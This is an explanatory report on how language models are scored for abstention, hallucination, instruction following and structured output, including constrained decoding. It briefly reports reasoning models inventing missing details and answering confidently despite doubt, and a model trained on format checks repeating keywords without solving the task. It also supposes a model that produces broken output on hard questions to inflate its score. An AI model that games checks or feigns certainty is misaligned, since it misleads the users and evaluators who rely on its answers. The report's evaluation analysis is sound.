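A score with a fixed penalty reflects one view of how bad errors are. A risk-coverage curve avoids choosing a penalty. The software makes the model answer every question and give a confidence figure, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and accepts them in that order. The curve plots risk, the error rate among the accepted answers, against coverage, the share of questions accepted so far. The idea is older than language models. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in recognition systems.

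The curve differs for the two calibrated sorters from the start of the report, even though both are 70% accurate. One gave every message a confidence of 0.7, and the other gave 0.9 to half of them and 0.5 to the rest.

| Coverage | Risk, constant confidence | Risk, two levels of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 75% | 30% | 23% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% |

The curves meet at full coverage, where risk is the overall error rate. A common summary is the area under the curve, where lower is better. It is 0.30 for the constant sorter and 0.16 for the other. The area depends on both accuracy and discrimination, so a model can lower it by answering more questions correctly or by ranking its answers better.

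The curve also contains the score for any penalty, since

score per question = coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × risk).

For the sorter with two levels, accepting everything scores 0.70 at L = 0, and accepting only the confident half scores 0.45. At L = 3, accepting everything scores −0.20, and accepting only the confident half scores 0.30. The two choices tie at 0.40 when L = 1, because the less confident half is right 50% of the time, which is the threshold at that value of L.

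The risk-coverage curve doesn't show whether the model would abstain at the right point by itself. Like AUROC, it ignores calibration, so an overconfident model can have an excellent curve and still answer far too often when told to abstain below 75% confidence. A model that answers or abstains without stating its confidence gives only one point on the curve. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini had 37% coverage and 57% risk. Telling it to guess moved it to 98% coverage and 78% risk, close to o4-mini's usual behaviour. Open rubrics with several penalties can give more points on the curve in this way, and they also test the model's own decisions about when to answer.

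### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience applies a penalty to a larger set of facts, and its results are published regularly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without search or other tools. They are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

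A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the numbers of each, the index is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This is the penalty score with L = 1, multiplied by 100, with partial answers counting the same as abstentions. The benchmark's hallucination rate is a separate figure:

i / (p + i + a).

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one. In the table, the share of wrong answers is calculated from the published figures for every model. The index is also calculated for the second and third models, and the hallucination rate for the first and last. Claude Fable 5.2's figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has a revised set of questions.

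| | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

In the 2025 results, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher on the index, because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error. That would lower the threshold for answering from 50% to 33% and raise most scores, but a model that refused every question would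 still get 0.

Scores have risen sharply since then, even though the October 2026 revision lowered most of them by removing questions that most models could answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with 67. Much of the improvement comes from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 gets only about 12% of all questions wrong, but that is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. When Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in 2025 with 13 points, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* likewise attributed its score mainly to accuracy and reported that hallucination rates remained high.

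Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, although neither is among the top three on the index. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate shows a model's restraint in answering but does not measure how much it knows, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

The choice of L = 1 affects which model leads. At L = 3, Fable 5.2's answers would score about 43, and a model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would score higher. This calculation holds the answers fixed, but Fable 5.2 might well abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

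### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model abstains only because it doesn't know it. Some questions, though, should not get a direct answer from anyone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

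Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Some questions lack necessary details, while others involve false premises, unclear intentions, matters of opinion, outdated information or things nobody knows. For some of the mathematics and science sets, the researchers took ordinary problems and deleted everything before the final question. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification, pointing out a false premise and expressing uncertainty all count as abstaining. SimpleQA's grader would not accept an expression of uncertainty as abstaining if the response also gave a wrong answer. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, grades the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

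Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were trained from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training targets. The models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Allowing longer reasoning raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. Abstention differed little between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

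One likely cause is the reward used in training. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage, and found that it abstained less often after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. That reward has the same flaw as accuracy, because it gives credit for a correct guess but never for abstaining.

These results cover models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are far behind those of late 2026. Later results from AA-Omniscience show that a reasoning model can also hold back when it doesn't know the answer. Before the October revision, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. But a model that declines to name an obscure court case won't necessarily notice that a question leaves out the dog's weight, which is a different skill.

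### Objections to stated penalties

People who use a chatbot rarely tell it how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a rubric are closer to everyday use in this respect. This matters little for the message sorter, because the company writes the instructions and can include a threshold. It matters more for a public chatbot. At L = 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 with the rubric and 0.05 without it, and a user who simply asks a question gets the behaviour behind the lower score. A benchmark can report both scores. The score without a rubric describes the model's default behaviour, and the difference between the two shows how much the model can adjust when given a rubric.

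The right penalty also depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented weight limit for a lift, and Horokh and Rizzo note that a wrong date of birth may be harmless in conversation but dangerous in a hospital. Results at several penalties, or a full risk-coverage curve, let readers choose the penalty that fits their use. They don't help when some errors within the same test are more harmful than others. Sending a report of a stolen account to the delivery team does more harm than sending them a question about an invoice, but if the sorter makes both errors, a single L deducts the same amount for each. Weighting each error by its harm would require someone to judge those harms, which Kalai and colleagues consider difficult.

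A third worry is that a model may learn to abstain more when the stated penalty is higher, without getting any better at telling which answers are wrong. The scores can partly show whether this has happened, because abstaining at random moves a score towards 0 but can't change its sign. A model that is right half the time scores −1 at L = 3 if it answers everything, and −0.2 if it declines four questions in five at random. To score above 0, it must pick out the questions it is more likely to get right. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right on half the SimpleQA questions or slightly fewer when told to guess, so with random abstention they would have scored about 0 or below at L = 1. They scored between 0.14 and 0.22, so they had some ability to tell which of their answers were more likely to be right. Their negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 show that this ability, or their use of it,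 was not good enough for the higher penalties.

Researchers disagree about whether models fail to recognize unanswerable questions or recognize them but don't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention, but they doubt that it fixes what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models do register internally whether a problem can be solved, but don't act on it by abstaining. If that is right, a rubric or further training could draw on information the model already has. If Kirichenko and colleagues are right, a stated penalty would mostly change how often a model abstains, with less effect on whether it abstains on the right questions.

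## How required output formats are specified and checked

The scores described so far assume that a program has already read the answer, and any confidence figure, from the model's output. Whether a program can do so is measured separately, and the result depends on how much of the output has to match the required format.

### Four levels of correctness

Suppose the company extends its message sorter to extract details. A customer writes, "I was charged twice in March for order 4471. Please send the money back." The schema now requires a category, an order number as an integer, a month, and a true-or-false field for whether the customer wants a refund. (The example leaves out the confidence field.) The model returns:

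```json
{"category": "billing", "order_number": 4417, "month": "March", "refund": true}
```

The last two digits of the order number are the wrong way round.

| Level | Requirement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | a program can read the output as JSON | 100% |
| Schema-valid | all fields are present, with permitted types and values | 100% |
| Correct fields | share of fields that match the reference | 75% |
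| Correct record | every field matches the reference | 0% |

The same output can score anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the level at which it is scored. The schema can't detect the error because 4417 and 4471 are both valid integers.

Other errors violate the schema but leave the contents correct. If the model writes the correct number in quotation marks, JSON treats it as text, which makes the record invalid. The fields score 100% if the scoring program converts text to numbers, 75% if it compares types strictly, and 0% if it gives no credit for the contents of invalid records.

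The score for whole records also falls as the number of fields grows. If a model gets each field right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 81% of four-field records fully correct but only 36% of twenty-field records. Software that issues refunds needs the whole record to be correct, while a monthly count of complaints by category needs only one field.

### Instructions that a program can check

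Many requirements on form don't involve a schema, such as a word limit. IFEval, the 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, covers 25 kinds of instruction in nine groups: keywords, language, length, required content such as a postscript, layout (including JSON), combinations such as two separate responses, upper and lower case, opening and closing text, and punctuation. A short program checks each instruction, and no language model judges the responses. The check for one of them, a reply without commas, fits in two lines of Python:

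```python
def no_commas(reply):
    return "," not in reply
```

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by attaching one to three random instructions to a basic request. They used a language model to find contradictory combinations and to reword the remaining prompts, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without the rewording, a model might do well by recognising one fixed phrase.

The 541 prompts contain 834 instructions. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions that the model follows, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it follows every instruction in the prompt. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports both for one version of Qwen2.5 7B, which followed 647 instructions (77.6%) and followed every instruction in 380 prompts (70.2%).

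Both scores also have a strict and a loose variant. The strict check tests the response as the model wrote it. The loose check also tests seven altered versions, made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and passes the response if any version passes. For example, a required closing phrase in bold type fails the strict check because of its asterisks but passes the loose one. The loose check can also pass a 60-word reply that has a 50-word limit, if removing the first line cuts ten words. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

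Papers differ in which of the four scores they report. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averages the two strict scores, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. The table shows GPT-4's results from 2023 averaged each way.

| Score reported | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.9% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.3% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.6% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.4% |
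| Average of the two strict scores | 80.2% |
| Average of all four | 81.3% |

These figures all describe the same responses yet differ by up to 8.5 points, so comparing two models' IFEval scores means little unless both use the same variant. The check programs can also be used to evaluate text that models generate as data. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists strict prompt-level accuracy among the measures for such text.

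### From IFEval to IFBench

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed the best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, at 95.0%. A year earlier, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) noted that models with as few as 2 billion parameters already scored above 80%.

IFBench tests models on 58 new kinds of instruction, because developers may have trained models on the 25 kinds in IFEval. Examples include writing two statements for every question, or writing every nth word in French. The instructions were added to 300 unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and people checked that each instruction suited its request. A second version of the test puts the instruction in a later message, which asks the model to rewrite its first response. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet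 all scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to overfitting, meaning that models have learned IFEval's instructions rather than the general skill. Difficulty must account for part of the gap, since they deliberately chose challenging instructions. One of their training experiments is better evidence of overfitting, because it kept IFEval's kinds of instruction and changed only the numbers in them. For instance, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such different ranges consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range.

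Scores on IFBench have since risen, though unevenly. In May, Ai2 (2026), which developed the benchmark, published results from tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, but three Claude models scored between 54% and 59%. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index at the time, so IFBench evidently measures something that the rest of that index mostly doesn't. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index, saying it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. The top score on its *IFBench Benchmark* page is now 83.3%, by Grok 4.3, only slightly above the best result in May.

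Scores from different organisations are again hard to compare. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 294 prompts with five attempts at each. Liquid AI, which develops small models and publishes its own ranking, uses all 300 prompts with the loose check. It also counts an empty response as breaking every instruction; otherwise, an empty response would satisfy an instruction to avoid commas.

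These checks test the form of a response but not its usefulness. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model, Tülu 3, using the check programs to provide the reward. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one extreme case, a model was asked to work out the best discount for a flower shop while using certain keywords and bold type. It kept repeating the keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem. Adding a second reward for overall quality brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6 but cut the IFBench score to 30%.

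### Comparing a record field by field

The Structured Output Benchmark, which Singh and colleagues published in April 2026, checks both the form and the contents of a model's output. It has 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from PDF documents such as tables and old scans, and 115 from recorded meetings. Models receive only a text version of each document and a transcript of each meeting, so the benchmark measures extraction rather than vision or speech recognition.

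The scoring program first turns each record into a list of paths and values. If a customer's message mentions two orders, the paths could be `orders.0.number` and `orders.1.number`. Value accuracy, the benchmark's main measure, is the share of reference paths where the output has exactly the same value. If the output doesn't conform to the schema, all its values count as wrong. On the Wikipedia records, they also count as wrong if the output's set of fields differs too much from the reference's. Leaving out one field of four is enough, even if the schema makes that field optional.

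The table gives the model with the highest value accuracy on each source. Records with complex schemas count for more in these averages.

| Source | Model | Schema-valid | Correct values | Entirely correct records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Documents | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | at most 0.9% |

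Across all sources, schema validity exceeded value accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points for all 21 models. Singh and colleagues conclude that extracting the right values is harder than following the schema. This holds for the Wikipedia records but less well for the ranking on documents, because invalid outputs score 0 for value accuracy. On documents, Gemma 4 31B scored 67.2% and GLM-4.7 scored 57.5%, but only 84.9% of GLM-4.7's outputs were valid. Dividing value accuracy by validity gives an accuracy within valid outputs of about 68% for both models. The same calculation gives 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its valid outputs may have come from easier documents.

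The low figure for meetings is partly due to exact matching. The answer "First of December" scored 0 because the reference had "December 1st". On a softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on the meetings, nearly double its value accuracy. The reference wording may also favour Gemini models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to draft or check the reference answers.

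The benchmark's overall score is less informative than its parts. It averages seven measures, four of which concern structure. One of these, the share of values with the right type, equals schema validity to three decimal places for every model, so validity in effect counts twice. GPT-5.4 ranks first overall, with 87.0% to GLM-4.7's 86.1%, even though GLM-4.7 gets more values and more whole records right. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth.

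### Near misses

Matching by path can reduce value accuracy to 0 because of a small structural difference. Suppose the model extracts all four fields correctly but puts them inside an extra field called `result`. The path `category` in the reference is then `result.category` in the output, and the other three paths change in the same way, so none of them match.

Tree edit distance measures how far apart two such records are. It treats each record as a tree, with a root, a branch for each field name and a leaf for each value. The distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one tree into the other, where a change adds, removes or renames one node. Removing the "result" node repairs the whole record, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity:

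1 − 1/10 = 0.90.

By the same formula, the record with order number 4417 has a similarity of 1 − 1/9 = 0.89, because renaming one of nine nodes would correct it. The two scores are almost equal, even though a line of code can remove the extra field, while nothing in the other record shows that its order number is wrong. Tree edit distance can therefore show how close a model came to the required structure, but it can't replace value accuracy.

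The measure can give each change its own penalty. Replacing "American" with "United States" could then be penalized less than replacing it with "Italian". Singh and colleagues suggest one such method, semantic tree edit distance, to remedy their own strict matching. They also suggest marking which lists have a fixed order. At present, a model that extracts two order numbers correctly but lists them in reverse is marked wrong on both, which makes sense for the lines of a receipt but not for an unordered set.

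### Function calls

When a language model uses a tool, it writes a function call, which is the name of a function and the values to run it with. To refund the customer, the model might write:

```python
refund(order_number=4471, reason="duplicate")
```

Comparing this text with a reference call would mark it wrong if the model put the reason first, even though the call would do the same thing. A matching program instead splits the call into its parts and checks that the function name is right, all required arguments are present, there are no unknown arguments, and each argument has the right type. It then compares each value with a list of acceptable ones, which might include both "duplicate" and "duplicate charge". Singh and colleagues count the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard among the benchmarks that test whether calls follow the format a tool's documentation requires.

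Matching works well for a single call, but a longer task often has several valid solutions. For example, the model might look up either the customer or the order first. Some newer benchmarks therefore ignore the calls and inspect the result. In AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, models carry out 657 office tasks in simulated business software. Programs then check for the required changes, such as a new entry in a customer database. The score is the share of required changes that the model made, or 0 if it changed something it should have left alone.

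Checking only the result makes format errors less visible. A model has up to 50 turns for each task, so it can send a malformed call, read the error message and try again without losing credit. Matching would record the malformed call as a failure. Matching is therefore useful for measuring how often the company's software would have to handle a broken call, although the result is the better guide to whether an agent gets its work done.

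### Format tests inside accuracy scores

A benchmark that reports only accuracy still tests format, because its scoring program has to find the answer first. If the message sorter gets 700 of 1,000 categories right but the program fails to find 60 of those, the reported accuracy is 64%. A sorter that is right 66% of the time would rank above it if the program could find all its answers. The program can also give a point to an answer that doesn't match the reference. If it searches for the first category name in "This isn't about delivery but billing", it finds "delivery", and it would give a point if the reference were mistakenly "delivery" too.

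Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, cite a well-known comparison of three programs for running MMLU, one of which was theirs. The scores and model rankings differed widely, though all three programs used the same questions. In Biderman and colleagues' own tests, switching from full answer texts to option letters reduced GPT-NeoX-20B to guessing on the easy part of ARC. On the harder part, the switch raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon 7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. The prompts also differed in another way, since only the one with letters showed the options, but seeing the options should have made the questions easier.

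An evaluation guide by Hugging Face's Open Evals team explains one reason for such differences. Software that compares the probabilities of the listed options always gets an answer, even from a model that would have written something else, whereas software that reads the model's text depends on what the model wrote. The guide also advises removing a reasoning model's intermediate reasoning before scoring, because the software might otherwise extract an option that the model considered and rejected.

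Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the scoring method contributes to models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the answers first with the usual automatic rules and then with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. Under the usual rules, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the harder part of ARC ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 under the usual rules to 0.92 with the judge.

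For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual rule compared the probabilities of the options, so the failures there did not come from errors in searching text. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.96 with both the rules and the language-model judge, so the study does not show that reliable scoring requires a language model. The rules for MATH simplified each expression and tested whether it was equivalent to the reference.

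Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are much less sensitive to prompts than earlier work suggested. This is true of average accuracy, but individual answers still changed in their own human check, in which people judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others on 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond. The gains and losses mostly cancel in the average, but that doesn't help a company that asks each question once, with one prompt.

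### Whether format failures should count

Whether to count an unreadable answer as wrong depends partly on what the prompt said. A model that adds "Sure, here is your answer" when the prompt asks for JSON and nothing else has broken an instruction. But if the prompt only asks for the category, and the scoring program rejects "Billing" because it expects a lower-case letter, the benchmark is at fault. Artificial Analysis tries not to penalise answers that follow the prompt's instructions, and its scoring programs accept some variation in form.

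How strictly to score format also depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher measuring how much chemistry a model has learned should give credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, but the company with the message sorter should do so only if its own software would accept that form. The most useful scoring program for the company is therefore the one it will use in its product, including any second attempts or repairs. People who publish a public benchmark can't know what software their readers use, which is a reason to report both a strict and a lenient score, as IFEval does, so that readers can see from the difference how much accuracy was lost to format.

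Leaving unreadable answers out of the calculation is worse than scoring them either strictly or leniently. Suppose the sorter gives the right category in 700 of its 1,000 replies, but 80 replies are unreadable, including 10 of the 700. It scores 70% under lenient scoring and 69% under strict scoring, but 75% if the company drops the unreadable replies. A model could raise such a score by producing broken output whenever a question is hard. Publishing the number of parse failures alongside the accuracy lets readers see when this has happened.

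## How forcing valid output affects correctness

Constrained decoding prevents many parse failures by blocking tokens that would break the required format. This can also change the answer, because the model has to write something else when its most probable text is blocked.

### From schema to blocked tokens

Before the model writes anything, the engine, which is the program that enforces the format, typically turns the schema into a grammar or an automaton. A grammar is a set of rules for building permitted texts, and an automaton is a map of states and the characters that lead from one state to the next. For the message sorter, one state comes just after the model opens the quotation marks around the category. From there, the only permitted characters are the first letters of the five category names.

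Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that follows. For each new token, the software:

1. updates the engine's state to match the text so far;
2. finds every token that could come next in a valid output;
3. runs the model to get a probability for each token in its vocabulary;
4. sets the probability of all other tokens to 0;
5. rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and picks a token.

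The loop ends when the model produces its end marker, which the engine permits only once the record is complete.

Suppose a customer asks for their money back, and the sorter has written `{"category": "` so far. The probabilities below are invented, and each category name counts as one token.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| refunds | 0.50 | 0 |
| billing | 0.30 | 0.60 |
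| account | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| delivery | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| technical | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| unknown | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Without the engine, the sorter would output "refunds", which is not on the company's list, half the time. The engine makes "billing" the most likely output, and that answer is both valid and correct.

### How blocking distorts the choice

The engine checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to complete one. Suppose another customer reports that a stranger has used their account to buy a phone. The sorter begins the category with "account" with probability 0.6 and "billing" with probability 0.4. It adds "fraud" after "account" nine times in ten, which makes the category invalid, but always closes the quotation marks after "billing".

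| | Probability of first token | Share of continuations that are valid | Share among valid outputs | Share with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| account | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 / 0.46 = 13% | 60% |
| billing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 / 0.46 = 87% | 40% |

If the company let the model write freely and discarded every invalid reply, 13% of the remaining replies would have the category "account". With blocking, the share is 60%. The engine allows "account" because it can still lead to a valid reply, but then blocks "fraud", so the model has to close the quotation marks, leaving "account" as the category.

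*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model writes random strings of five binary digits, and the format permits only 00000 and strings that start with 1. The 17 valid strings are equally likely, but blocking produces 00000 half the time instead of one time in 17.

Neither 13% nor 60% is the chance that "account" is the right category. It probably is right for a message about a stolen account, so the distortion helps in this case. Removing the distortion restores the model's original relative probabilities for the valid outputs, which improves the answers only if those probabilities favor correct outputs.

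Grammar-aligned decoding aims to remove the distortion that forcing valid output causes in a model's probabilities. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains the correction that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to complete a valid output. If "account" has a probability of 0.6 and a 0.1 chance of leading to valid output, its weight is 0.06. If "billing" has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to valid output, its weight stays at 0.4. Computing this chance exactly is infeasible for realistic outputs, so their method, ASAp, starts with an overestimate and lowers it whenever a sample turns out to be invalid. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp becomes slow when many different errors are possible, because it must encounter each error before it can exclude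 it.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor once for each grammar, using 1,000 outputs that the model wrote without constraints. They tested it with Mistral 7B, an older open model, on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. On 12 of them, one version came at least as close to the correct distribution as plain blocking did. That version took 2.5 seconds per output, versus 16.6 for ASAp. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output. These tests measured closeness to the model's own distribution, not whether the formulas or queries were right.

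Another approach is to train the model on the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports that output quality under constrained decoding rose by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes.

### When blocking cannot hurt

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking can't make a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. If the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same, then

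P(correct answer with blocking) = P(correct answer without blocking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where Z at each step is the total probability of the permitted tokens on the way to the correct answer. No Z can exceed 1, so the division never lowers the probability. If "account" is right in the example, its probability as a valid answer rises from 0.06 to 0.06 / (1 × 0.1) = 0.6. If "billing" is right, it stays at 0.4. Grammar-aligned decoding would raise that to 0.87, so the distortion can forgo a gain but can't cause a loss.

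The proof requires that the format permits the correct answer, that the reasoning is finished before the constraint begins, and that an unreadable answer counts as wrong. An example from Geng and colleagues shows why the last condition matters. A model is about to answer a mathematics problem with "89,000", but the format permits only digits. The engine blocks the comma, and the model might write another zero instead, producing "890000". A lenient scoring program would have accepted "89,000", so under that program the constraint turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

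### How well engines follow schemas

The proof also assumes an engine that permits exactly the outputs that fit the schema. JSONSchemaBench tests how closely real engines meet this assumption. For the benchmark, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as GitHub, the Washington Post and the configuration files of Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. They tested four open engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, XGrammar and Outlines) and the structured-output services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

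Three kinds of coverage describe how many schemas an engine can handle. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which its test output was valid. True coverage is the share for which it permits every valid output and no invalid one, which a finite test can't establish. Empirical coverage divided by declared coverage gives the compliance rate, which measures how far users can trust an engine once it has accepted their schema.

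The open engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, which generated one output per schema. A run counted as a failure if compiling the schema or generating the output took more than 40 seconds. The table gives empirical coverage, and also declared coverage for the largest schemas.

| | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields | Accepted, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
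| Schema in the prompt, no engine | 90% | 65% | 13% | – |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% | 60% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% | 61% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% | 69% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | below 1% | below 1% |

OpenAI rejected 91% of the largest schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more than any other engine, but fewer than half of its outputs were valid. An engine can fail after accepting a schema because it ignores some of the rules or because it runs out of time, which was the main problem for Outlines. The official JSON Schema test suite shows the same trade-off between accepting schemas and enforcing their rules. Of its 45 feature categories, XGrammar rejected schemas in only three but let invalid records through in 38, whereas Guidance rejected schemas in 25 and let invalid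 records through in one.

Efficiency has three parts: the time to compile the schema, the time until the first token, and the time for each later token. On the function-call schemas, Llama 3.1 8B took about 15 milliseconds per token without an engine, 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6 with Guidance. Guidance can be faster than no engine because it inserts text without running the model where the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field name. Geng and colleagues compared speeds only on schemas that all the engines could process. Otherwise, an engine that handled only short, simple schemas would have looked faster than it was.

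The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, so its developers have a stake in the ranking. The results date from January 2025, and engines have changed since.

### Large schemas and the providers' own modes

ExtractBench, by Ferguson and Pennington, tests whether models can extract data from PDF documents into large schemas with correct contents as well as valid format. It has 35 documents, five schemas and 12,867 reference values. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, were first given the schema in the prompt, with no engine to enforce it, and produced valid output in 107 of 210 attempts (51%).

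The headline pass rate is 4.6%, and 6.9% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, mostly because no model produced a valid record for the financial reporting schema. The rate is calculated over the schemas' fields, 3,086 per model, rather than the 12,867 values, and every field of an invalid output counts as wrong. The financial reporting schema has 369 fields and accounts for 84% of the fields counted. Without it, the pass rate is 28%. Within valid outputs alone, the rate is 73%, although these outputs tended to come from easier documents.

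Ferguson and Pennington then repeated all 210 attempts with the providers' structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding. Validity fell to 37%, and the best model's pass rate fell to 5.5%. Nearly all of the drop in validity came from the CV schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs out of 42 before every provider's structured-output mode rejected it. On the other four schemas, valid outputs fell only from 81 to 77 out of 168.

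Those totals combine gains for some models with losses for others. On research papers, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 6% to 51% and GPT-5's from 0% to 32%. The two Claude models fell from 17% and 49% to 0%, and produced valid output only for the sports results schema. Every model stayed at 0% on the financial schema. In the first run, commas before a closing bracket caused 20 of the failures on that schema. Constrained decoding prevents this error, so other limits, such as those on schema size or output length, probably caused the failures in the second run.

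On credit agreements, which use a 13-field schema, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 87% to 70% when its output was forced to be valid. Ferguson and Pennington suggest that keeping track of the grammar competes with the model's attention to the document. But the engine keeps track of the grammar, not the model, and GPT-5.2 improved slightly on the same documents. The 17-point drop also amounts to only 22 fields across ten documents, so problems with two documents could account for it.

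### The dispute over reasoning

Rejected schemas are easy to notice, but whether a required format makes models reason worse is more contested. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and other formats on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. The three reasoning tasks were solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects that people swap. The paper reported that accuracy on these tasks fell under format restrictions, and generally fell further under stricter ones. On classification tasks, where the model chooses from a list of labels, JSON often did as well as free text or better.

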